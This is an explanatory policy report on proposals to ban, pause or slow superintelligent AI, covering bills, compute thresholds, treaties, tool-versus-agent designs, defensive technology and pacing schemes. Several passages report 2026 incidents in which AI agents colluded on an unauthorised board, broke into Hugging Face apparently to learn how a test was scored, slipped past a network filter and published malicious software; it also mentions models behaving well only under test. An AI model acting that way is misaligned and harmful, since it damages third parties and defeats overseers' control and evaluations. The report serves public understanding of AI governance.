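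The Sanders and Casar bill relies on the same idea when it requires plans before development and bans precursor abilities. But two of those abilities are very broad. Any chatbot that can write a convincing lie can deceive people, and an agent that edits its own instructions arguably modifies its own functions. Read literally, the list could ban many systems in daily use, although Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. The department would have to decide how much deception to allow.

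### A threshold that ages

A limit on computing power is easy to check, but researchers keep finding ways to build equally capable systems with less of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for five years, developers could match a system that now takes 10²⁵ operations with less than a hundredth as many.

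The sponsors' answer is to adjust the limit every year. To hold it at the same level of ability, the department would have to cut it by about 65% annually. After roughly eight years, the limit would equal what one present-day gaming computer can do in a year. Inspectors who can find a building full of chips can't search every home. The trend could slow well before then, and some of the improvements that Epoch measured may work only in large systems. Even so, a limit of this kind is much better suited to delaying development for some years than to enforcing a permanent ban.

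Lawmakers have also disagreed about where to set the initial threshold. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier bill that would set up a federal testing programme, put it at 10²⁶ operations, ten times as high. The bill would also let the energy secretary propose a new definition by rule, which may matter more than the starting figure. Developers can improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to work on each answer, and neither adds to the operations used in training, so changing only the number would not account for these improvements.

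MIRI's draft tries to address this problem by banning some of the research that makes training more efficient. This would keep the limit useful for longer, but it would also have governments forbid ideas, as Bill Joy had wanted. A researcher can think of a more efficient method without a data centre and describe it in a few pages.

### Rivals and inspectors

Opponents of the bill ask what would happen if the United States stopped and China did not. Some Democrats share this worry. In November 2025, three Democrats and three Republicans sponsored a Senate resolution that calls American dominance in AI a critical national need (BillTrack50, 2025). According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement.

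In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan, a fierce anti-communist, had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would make a similar agreement on superintelligence a goal of American foreign policy and use export controls to slow other countries down. But the domestic pause would begin immediately, whether or not other countries joined.

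How dangerous that is depends on the length of the American lead and on whether people can control a superintelligence. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he was right, the United States could stop for some months and still be level or ahead, but the pause in the bill has no fixed length. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and an American halt at least leaves one fewer country racing to build it. If people can control it, the country that stops may end up taking orders from the one that did not. A government that rejects both extremes can still find it hard to choose, which is why many supporters of a ban put so much weight on a treaty. Later proposals for a unilateral halt try to do without one.

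A treaty would need inspections. Reagan and Gorbachev let each other's inspectors watch the destruction of more than 2,600 missiles under their 1987 treaty. Like missiles, AI chips are physical objects. One Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones, and large groups of them need a lot of power and cooling. MIRI's draft therefore has governments track the chips and check how their owners use them. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden training from permitted uses, such as running a translation service on the same machines, without stealing the owner's secrets.

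The trained system itself is harder to control than a missile, because someone can copy it onto a few disks. The Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme shows the danger of a ban without inspectors. Countries may be more tempted to cheat on a ban on AI than on one on germ weapons, because few generals doubt the value of intelligent machines.

Some people who share the sponsors' fears would start with inspections. Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, called in September for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Washington the same week and agreed to set up an AI safety channel (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*,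 CBS News, 2026). Such a channel could help the two governments handle an accident, but it does not limit what either country may build.

### The administration's position

The Trump administration opposes compulsory limits. According to The Standard, its Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licences for new models, though it also contains national security measures. Charters like those Sanders and Casar propose would contradict the order. Trump prefers voluntary arrangements. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that an order he signed in June 2026 lets developers choose whether to share models with the government before release.

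At the United Nations in September, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He also said he would drop the word "artificial" because it makes the technology sound fake. Trump therefore seems to agree with the ban's sponsors that superintelligence could be real and extremely powerful, though he treats it as a prize for one country and Sanders treats it as a danger to all countries.

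On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". An independent auditor could still be useful, because the summer's incidents came partly from badly configured tests that an outsider might have caught. However, the accord does not commit anyone to stop, even if the auditor's report is bad.

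Sanders's office had already questioned such promises, claiming that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken no meaningful steps to keep theirs. In earlier policies, Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders is sponsoring legislation to regulate these companies, so his office is not a neutral judge, but the promises did have a real weakness, because each company decided for itself when its own promise applied. Some of the companies' leaders have since asked for a slower pace across the industry, partly because a company that keeps such a promise alone can lose ground to its rivals.

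### Prospects in Congress and Parliament

Neither American bill has become law. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it remained in early November, and the House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Los Angeles Times thought the proposal was unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans controlled and that had failed to agree on much milder rules.

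Every unfinished bill lapses in January 2027, when the members elected in the November 2026 midterms take their seats, so the sponsors will have to introduce theirs again. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona and one of the original sponsors, wants the pause and the ban at the top of her party's agenda from "day 1". Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, any bill the new Congress passes would still need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

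The bill may affect the next presidential election more than it affects the law. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that its supporters see it as a priority for candidates as well as for Congress. Some employees of AI companies have endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the present course would most likely end in catastrophe. They are a few of the many thousands of people who work at AI companies, but they know the work and have a financial interest in continuing it.

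Britain also has a bill. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported in September that lawmakers there were seeking a ban. The government controls most of the House of Commons' time, so a bill without ministers' support rarely becomes law. If a ban passed, it would matter mainly because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. Google could move the research to California, though some staff might refuse to go.

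### Opinion polls

Polls generally show large majorities for caution. The Future of Life Institute released a survey of 2,000 American adults with its Statement in October 2025. About 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, and only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% combines people who would accept a safe superintelligence with people who would refuse any, so it doesn't measure support for a permanent ban like the one in the American bill.

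In January 2025 YouGov polled more than 2,000 British adults on AI laws for the campaign group ControlAI. About 60% supported a law against developing AI "smarter than humans", and 87% supported making developers prove their systems are safe before release. Those who favour proof before release but not a ban would presumably be satisfied with licensing. The phrase "smarter than humans" is also vague, so some respondents may have pictured a better chatbot and others a machine that could govern the country.

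Campaigners paid for both surveys and chose the questions. Gallup, which has less of a stake in the answer, surveyed more than 3,000 Americans in the spring of 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and about 10% preferred speed. Gallup did not ask about superintelligence, and people can support rules on data security without fearing extinction. Still, the support for a slower pace is striking in a survey for a group that worries about losing the AI race to China.

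None of these questions mentioned prison sentences, a halt to new models or the chance that China would carry on. People often support a policy in general but change their minds when they hear what they would have to give up. The polls are also weak evidence of how much people care. In a 2026 survey by the Associated Press, the research centre NORC and the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about the effect of AI on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. A voter who opposes a data centre because of its water use may support Sanders's bill without having thought about superintelligence, and may lose interest if the company finds another way to cool its chips.

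## 2019 to 2026: limited machines, defensive technology and a slower pace

A law against superintelligence would still let companies build less powerful machines, and someone would have to decide which of those are safe enough. Since 2019, several researchers have suggested where to draw the line. Others would rather build defences first, merge people with machines, or slow development without banning it.

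### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that people could get the abilities of a superintelligence from a large collection of AI services, rather than from the usual picture of a single machine that improves itself, which Good and de Garis had shared. Each service would do one kind of task with a fixed amount of computing power and then stop. A translation service, for example, would receive a contract in Korean and return it in English.

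Suppose a health ministry wants a vaccine for a new strain of influenza. One service could search the research literature, another could propose molecules, and a third could predict side effects. Ministry staff would compare the results and decide what to test. Together the services might do better than any human team, but none of them would pursue a goal for months.

Drexler applied the same idea to recursive self-improvement. Services that write and test software would help engineers build better services, so AI research could become very fast without a machine rewriting itself. He wanted to limit how people organise the machines without limiting how capable the machines become.

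This works only if people can divide most valuable work into bounded tasks and keep up with the decisions in between. The ministry's staff might be able to review ten proposals a week. If the services produced ten thousand, the staff would probably ask another service to choose among them, and later let it order the tests as well. They would then have built an agent without deciding to. A ministry that refused would get its vaccine later than its neighbours, so this path can turn into a race as ministries take steps that each seem a sensible way to save time.

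### Keeping three properties apart

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a more explicit limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He distinguished autonomy (how far a system acts without direction), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He would allow machines that are strong in one or two of these, but not in all three. The table gives some examples.

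| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High | Yes |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | Moderate | Yes |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | High | Yes |
| Agent that could run a company by itself | High | High | High | No |

Each permitted machine leaves people something essential to do. The chatbot's user has to decide whether to follow its advice, and the car can only drive. A machine with all three properties could take over one person's whole job or everyone's.

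To enforce the limit, Aguirre suggested capping training at 10²⁷ operations and a finished system's speed at 10²⁰ operations per second. The training cap is a hundred times the threshold at which the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would begin. Roughly 100,000 H100 chips would be needed to run at the speed cap, and at that speed a computer would reach the training cap in about four months. He would also make anyone who builds a machine with all three properties pay for the harm it does, even if they had been careful.

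Aguirre's rule is difficult to apply because all three properties come in degrees. One programming agent might work for ten minutes before asking its user a question, and another might work for a week. A regulator would have to set a limit somewhere between them, and companies would design products to fall just within it. The rule has also become more disruptive since Aguirre proposed it. In March 2025 agents were unreliable at long tasks and few businesses depended on them. By late 2026 companies were selling agents that had all three properties to a considerable degree, so a strict limit would take working products away from customers. Aguirre's path can easily become a ban, because a regulator who lowers the caps enough will forbid the chatbot too.

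### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, has tried to design a machine that is very intelligent but does not act. He and his colleagues described the design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit to build it, with about $30 million in donations.

Scientist AI would have two parts. The first would generate theories to explain the available data and estimate how likely each one is. The second would use those theories to answer questions with a probability. The system would treat a sentence in its training data as something a person wrote for a reason, rather than as a fact. If a thousand web pages claim that a pill cures baldness, a system trained to imitate them might repeat the claim, whereas Scientist AI would consider the theory that the writers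 were selling the pill.

Bengio and his colleagues suggest using it for scientific research and as a guardrail on other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm and block it if the probability was above a set limit. That limit would have to be very strict. If it was one in a million, and agents took ten million actions a day just inside it, people could expect ten serious harms a day. Most actions would be much safer than that, but an agent might divide a harmful plan into many steps that each look harmless.

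Even a machine that only answers questions can affect events. If Scientist AI publicly predicted that a bank would probably fail, customers might withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Training that rewarded accurate predictions could then favour answers that cause what they predict. Developers could reduce this problem by asking how likely the event would be if nobody saw the answer.

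The design also requires that training a system to predict does not give it hidden goals, and that its estimates stay accurate in situations unlike its training data. Nobody has shown that either holds for a system far more capable than people. Even if a Scientist AI were harmless, a company could use it to work out how to build better agents, which would speed up the race.

### Turning tools into agents

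The writer Gwern Branwen gave the main objection to all three proposals in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016). An agent saves its owner the time and wages of the people needed to operate a tool. A trading firm whose staff approve every purchase will lose money to a firm whose program buys immediately. Agents may also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to study. A chemistry program that picks its own next experiment learns more from a hundred experiments than one that waits for somebody to send it data.

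Anthropic's experience supports the economic half of this argument. The company could have used Claude only to answer questions, but it relies heavily on agents.

A tool is also easy to convert into an agent. A short program can prompt it for the best next step towards a goal, carry out that step, report the result and repeat. Hobbyists did this with Auto-GPT in the spring of 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release. It worked badly, mostly because the model made mistakes and then built on them, but a better model makes fewer mistakes. A company that runs the tool on its own computers can look for customers who use it this way and cut them off, but it can't stop people who have their own copies of the model.

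Society sometimes refuses to automate a job. Autopilots have been able to land airliners since the 1960s, but regulators still require pilots on board. No airline loses passengers by obeying, because its rivals have to obey too. A rule that kept people in charge of AI tools could work the same way within one country. It would need a treaty to work between countries, and inspectors would have to check how people use a model as well as how much computing power went into it.

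### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would put less effort into restricting machines and more into protecting people from them. He set out this idea, which he called d/acc, in "My Techno-Optimism" (2023), partly in answer to Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. D/acc is a version of Bostrom's differential technological development with the added condition that the defences should not put anybody in charge of everyone else.

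Air filters meet this condition. A school that installs them protects its pupils against any airborne germ, including one that nobody has identified, and no authority has to watch laboratories. Worldwide surveillance of biologists might prevent more attacks, but whoever ran it would gain enormous power. Better defences would also weaken the case for an AI Nanny, because people who feel safe have less reason to accept one.

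The path works if defenders can gain the advantage in time in every field where an attack could be catastrophic. Computer security gives some evidence. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the number was typical of what AI was finding across the industry. A rural hospital with old software and two technicians could not fix problems at that rate. Attackers can search for the same flaws with the same kind of AI, so the hospital could be in more danger than before, even while the best-defended companies became safer.

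Defence also works best against threats somebody has thought of. A filter stops germs, but a superintelligence that meant people harm could choose a method they had not prepared for. The most useful defensive tool may also be a more capable AI. A company could therefore describe almost any new model as defensive, and this path would become an ordinary race to build more capable AI.

### A temporary cut in computing power

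Buterin recognised that defences might not be ready in time. In "d/acc: one year later" (2025), he suggested making people who use, deploy or develop AI liable for damage. As a stronger fallback, he suggested that governments prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

Every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that needed new permission each week, signed by three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so no country could switch off its rivals' chips and keep its own running. If one of the bodies refused to sign, all the chips would stop. Ordinary laptops and phones would keep working.

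With a tenth of the computing power, a training run that now takes three months would take two and a half years. With a hundredth, it would take 25 years. But Epoch AI estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, they would offset a 90% cut in about 27 months and a 99% cut in about 53. Methods would probably improve more slowly than that, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Even so, the figures support a cut lasting a year or two but not a permanent one.

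The component would have to be in the chips before the emergency. Chips already in use don't have it, and companies would need several years to replace them. A country that made its own chips could leave the component out. Requiring all three signatures makes the system easy to stop, as intended, but it also lets each body shut down every data centre on earth, including those that hospitals rely on. Governments might not trust anyone with that power. One body could also turn the temporary cut into a ban by refusing to sign for ten years.

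### Merging, and what implants can do

Defensive technology alone would not give people a place in a world of much more capable minds. Buterin suggested in 2023 that people might eventually keep a place by merging with the machines, starting with devices that connect brains to computers. This is de Garis's Cyborg option, and surgeons have begun implanting early devices of this kind.

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, a paralysed American, became the first person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. The implant has 1,024 electrodes, and he uses it to move a cursor and play computer games by thinking about moving his hand. Within weeks some of the electrode threads slipped out of place, and engineers changed the software to recover the lost performance. About twenty people had joined Neuralink's trials by early 2026. In 2024 researchers at the University of California,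 Davis, reported on a man with motor neurone disease whose implant let a computer speak the words he was trying to say. The system got up to 97.5% of the words right at about 32 words a minute, compared with around 160 in normal speech.

These results are wonderful for the patients, but the implants restore abilities that other people already have. Merging would need implants that make a healthy person think better. The nearest evidence comes from a 2018 study of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Stimulation based on their own brain activity improved their performance in memory tests by about a third, which is far less than people would need to keep up with a superintelligence.

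A faster connection may not help much either. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that people act at about ten bits per second, whether typing, talking or playing video games. The estimate measures behaviour and could miss some of what happens in a person's head. But if it is roughly right, the brain limits people more than the keyboard does. An Anthropic employee who can't read everything the company's agents produce still couldn't with an implant. The software could summarise the work and suggest a decision, but the more of the thinking it did, the less the person would contribute.

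Giving everyone an implant would also take about 320 years if surgeons worked at the rate at which they now perform cataract operations worldwide, roughly 25 million a year. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to use ultrasound and specially designed molecules instead of electrodes. That could remove the need for surgery but not the limit in the brain.

Merging with machines becomes a race if armies or employers favour people who have implants, since everyone else would then have to get one or fall behind. It could also be banned if most people decided that enhanced people threatened them. The immediate problem is timing, because Neuralink took about eight years from its founding to its first patient, while AI companies now release new models every few months. People who hope to merge therefore need someone to slow AI development first.

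### Promises to pause

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing AI as moderating when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a given level of capability. The work continues, but not as fast as it could.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out one way of doing this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities.
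2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous ability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only if they meet agreed safety thresholds.

They considered several versions, from purely voluntary pauses that rely on public pressure to legally required ones. The most important step is the one in which other developers stop, because it removes the penalty for finding a problem. Without it, a company that tests carefully falls behind one that does not.

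In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and withdrew the promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. There was some logic to this, since a company that pauses while its rivals continue may only change who builds the dangerous model. But companies are also most tempted to cut corners when competition is close.

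### The incidents of 2026

Five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would be scored.

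Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" in which some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast comes from someone who sells competing systems. Still, the agents did far more than anyone had asked, and the damage was small mainly because their abilities were still limited.

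In late July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

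Later that month OpenAI paused again, this time stopping the training and testing of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, so it did not stop all work on advanced models for long, though it is unclear when training of the most capable ones resumed.

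These pauses show that companies can stop when something alarms them. But they match only the weakest version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, because each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and its rivals did not have to join in.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 initial signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists. The number soon passed 1,200.

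They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to slow down together. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. If two AI companies both slow down, they have more time for safety and neither loses customers, but if only one does, it loses customers and the other's model is as dangerous as before.

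The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting a deliberate pace, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* endorsed the request because a government that has prepared the tools can still decide not to use them. Asking for so little probably helped to attract senior signatories, but it also let a company sign and carry on as before.

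Anthropic had already suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with US export controls, and officials' concerns had led OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). The government could therefore hold back a release within weeks, but holding back training is harder because officials may not know it is happening.

### Amodei's three steps

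On 12 September Amodei published a plan. He gave two reasons for it, the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His steps were:

- Companies give outside evaluators continuous access, like an employee's, to check safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
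- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China, and take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

The evaluators matter to the other steps because nobody will trust a promise to go slowly unless someone inside the company can confirm it. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The second step may need a change in the law, because competing companies that agree to slow down can look like a cartel. He wanted governments to allow limited exemptions for safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Development would then pass through checkpoints, where a model that had reached a certain level of ability could be developed further only if its developer showed that it had particular safety properties.

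Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that one or two extra years now could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers would use the time to make systems safer to run, study alignment, learn to read what happens inside a model and improve their tests. He has a point about the value of experiments on present models, but the same reasoning suggests that future models will be even better for such experiments, so it can't be used to decide when to pause.

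Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, gives three reasons for rejecting a full pause: authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei never explains the last belief, and asked whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined. If he would, his position would be close to MIRI's proposal, differing mainly over whether China would agree; if he would not, the danger from China would not be his main reason for rejecting a pause.

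### The evaluators by December

Companies had made the most progress on the first step. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. The team has six people and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's employees may share almost anything with them except user data, legal matters and model architecture. Anthropic can't forbid METR to publish, but it can ask for cuts in categories fixed beforehand.

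OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi quotes the terms Apollo accepted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six of Apollo's people will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their makers. OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so, which is sensible because they at least learn that something is missing.

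Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the assessors got less. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. An engineer who wanted to report that a manager had ignored a warning might well stay silent. OpenAI says there are no standards for this kind of work yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, thought the company was quietly withdrawing Altman's promise.

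More than a hundred researchers and others had suggested some standards in September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) includes full editorial control for evaluators, several organisations with different expertise, and no other significant business with the company they examine. Neither company fully meets the condition on editorial control. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which may not meet the condition on business ties because it announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

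The cuts to METR's report on Anthropic's research speed show why editorial control matters. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. But similar cuts could also remove important evidence from the evaluators' reports.

### Limits on the rate of progress

The second step remained mostly a set of proposals. The White House Accord encouraged outside evaluators but set no limit on speed. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They thought that even a machine that did what people intended could escape their control if people no longer understood it. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026),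 the limits would rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable.

OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, and it tends to fall smoothly as models grow, so developers could agree to stop at a given perplexity until they had better monitoring.

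The measure has serious weaknesses. Pachocki admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI has published its scores, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted text better than humans, but those models could do hardly anybody's job. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

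Amodei wants a law instead of an agreement between companies. Under the law, public agencies or licensed testers could block training as well as release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. The wait would slow recursive self-improvement directly, because each generation of AI would start work on the next one later.

### What Anthropic delayed

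Anthropic put some of this into practice on its own. It delayed the start of training for its next large model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and reassigned more than 100 employees to safety work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

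Six weeks of delay is a sacrifice in an industry where leading companies are often only a few months apart. But delays alone would cancel the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR measured only if the company paused for about 25 weeks a year.

Pausing releases may do even less to slow research. According to The Indian Express, the models behind the acceleration were unreleased ones that Anthropic used internally. Employees with the best of them reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Such self-reports are often too high, but customers' access clearly has little to do with the speed of the company's own research. The 14-day wait is better suited to slowing research because it applies to internal use, but it is short. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, one every month or two, so a two-week wait would leave most of that time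 for using each new model. A 90-day wait could be longer than the interval between models.

All of these measures are voluntary, and Anthropic showed in February that it can withdraw a promise. It also has new shareholders to satisfy since it went public on 19 November, at a value that reached $2 trillion on the first day and then fell to about $1.3 trillion. More broadly, thezvi complains that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence in the hope of setting a good example on the way. Other companies may follow that example, as some did with evaluators, but Anthropic's racing may also encourage them to race.

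On the third step, the American and Chinese governments had agreed only on the safety channel. Neither had accepted a limit on what its companies may build. Pacing could become a race again as soon as one large company stopped cooperating, or become a ban if developers could never provide the evidence a checkpoint required.

The four paths can be combined. For example, a government could slow the development of the most capable agents, allow narrow tools, and use the extra time to work on vaccines and computer security. The table compares the paths one by one.

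| Path | What it limits | Who must cooperate | How to check compliance | Whether it can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited machines | Autonomy, or its combination with generality and intelligence | Every developer of general systems, and everyone who holds a copy of one | Tests before release, records of computing power, and checks on how people use models | Only while a common rule stops companies gaining an advantage from agents |
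| Defensive acceleration | Little in normal times; computing power in an emergency | People who fund and install defences; for the cut, chipmakers and the main governments | Trials of the defences, and weekly permissions built into chips | The defences can, if they keep improving; the cut is meant to last a year or two |
| Merging | Nothing by itself | Regulators, doctors and eventually most of humanity | Medical trials can test safety, but nobody has a test for who is really in charge | Doubtful, because the machine half can improve much faster than the brain |
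| Slower pace | The speed of training, release and internal use | The leading companies, then the United States and China | Evaluators inside companies, shared measures of capability, and inspections | Perhaps months on voluntary promises; longer with a law and a treaty |

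## 1974 to 2026: models of when, if ever, to build

Anyone who wants to slow AI down has to say how long to wait and what people would gain by waiting. Economists began studying a general version of this problem in 1974, with dams and forests in mind, and several writers have since built similar models for AI. These models are mainly useful for finding out which disagreements would change the answer. They can't supply a date, because nobody knows the right numbers to put into them.

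### Option value

In 1974, the American economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a government deciding whether to develop a natural area. It might dam a valley now, or wait a few years while biologists find out what lives there. If it waits, it can still build the dam later, but if it builds and then learns that the valley was unique, it can't get the valley back. They showed that the government should therefore be slower to build than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests, even if it doesn't mind taking risks. The option value of waiting is what the government gains by keeping the choice open until it knows more.

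The French economist Claude Henry reached much the same result in the same year. He showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. Waiting has this extra value only if the choice is hard to undo and people will learn something that could change their minds.

An invented example shows how this could apply to superintelligence. A machine has an 80% chance of success, for a gain of 100, and a 20% chance of failure, for a loss of 1,000. Waiting reveals whether the machine is safe, but the delay reduces the value of the benefits by a tenth.

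| Choice | If the machine is safe (80%) | If it is unsafe (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | −120 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then build only if it is safe | 90 | 0 | 72 |

Waiting is the best choice because it keeps anyone from building the unsafe machine. It is also better than a permanent ban, so a supporter of a ban who accepted these numbers should prefer a pause that ends with a test.

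The value of waiting depends on how many unsafe machines the test catches. Suppose it passes every safe machine but also some unsafe ones. Each percentage point of unsafe machines it misses lowers the value of waiting by 2, so the value falls from 72 to zero at 36%. If the test misses more than 36%, it is useless here, because people would do better never to build, even after a pass. If machines have learned to behave well during tests, their makers may not know what percentage of unsafe ones the test misses.

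### A careless rival

Now suppose that a rival may build its own machine during the wait, with probability *q*. The rival is less careful and fails 40% of the time, so its machine is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −340. The value of waiting becomes:

72 × (1 − *q*) − 340 × *q* = 72 − 412*q*

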